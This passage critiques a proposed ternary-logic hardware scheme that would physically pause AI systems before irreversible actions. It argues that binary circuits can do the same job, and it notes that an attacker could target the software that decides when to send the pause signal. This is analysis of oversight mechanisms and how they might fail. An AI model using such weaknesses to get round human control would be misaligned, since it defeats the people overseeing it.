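A few proposals call for a different kind of logic. *A Ternary Logic Hardware Proposal for Democratic AI Governance* (Goukassian, 2026) describes three-valued circuits made of resistive memory, in which +1 means proceed, −1 means refuse, and 0 forces a pause before any irreversible action. *Constitutional AI Governance*, on the same website, argues that no software could bypass the pause because it would be a physical halt. It lists building a prototype as future work, and *Technical Analysis*, also on that site, calls such a processor speculative.

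Binary chips can represent three outcomes without three voltages, because two bits have four combinations, which is enough for proceed, refuse and pause. HackerNoon's *The Code That Could Save Lives* shows the same three states in a few lines of ordinary software.

The proposed halt comes from null convention logic, an existing circuit style in which a gate waits until all its inputs have arrived. Engineers already build this on binary chips, usually with two wires for each signal, where both wires low means "no data yet". These waits happen constantly during normal operation and don't depend on whether an action is ethical. Some program would have to judge that and send the pause signal, and an attacker could target the program instead of the gate.

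A binary chip could enforce the pause just as well, with a circuit that blocks an output until someone approves it. The ternary version would need larger adders and multipliers, a new manufacturing process and new software. Buyers would pay for these changes and get a chip that does less than the one they already have.
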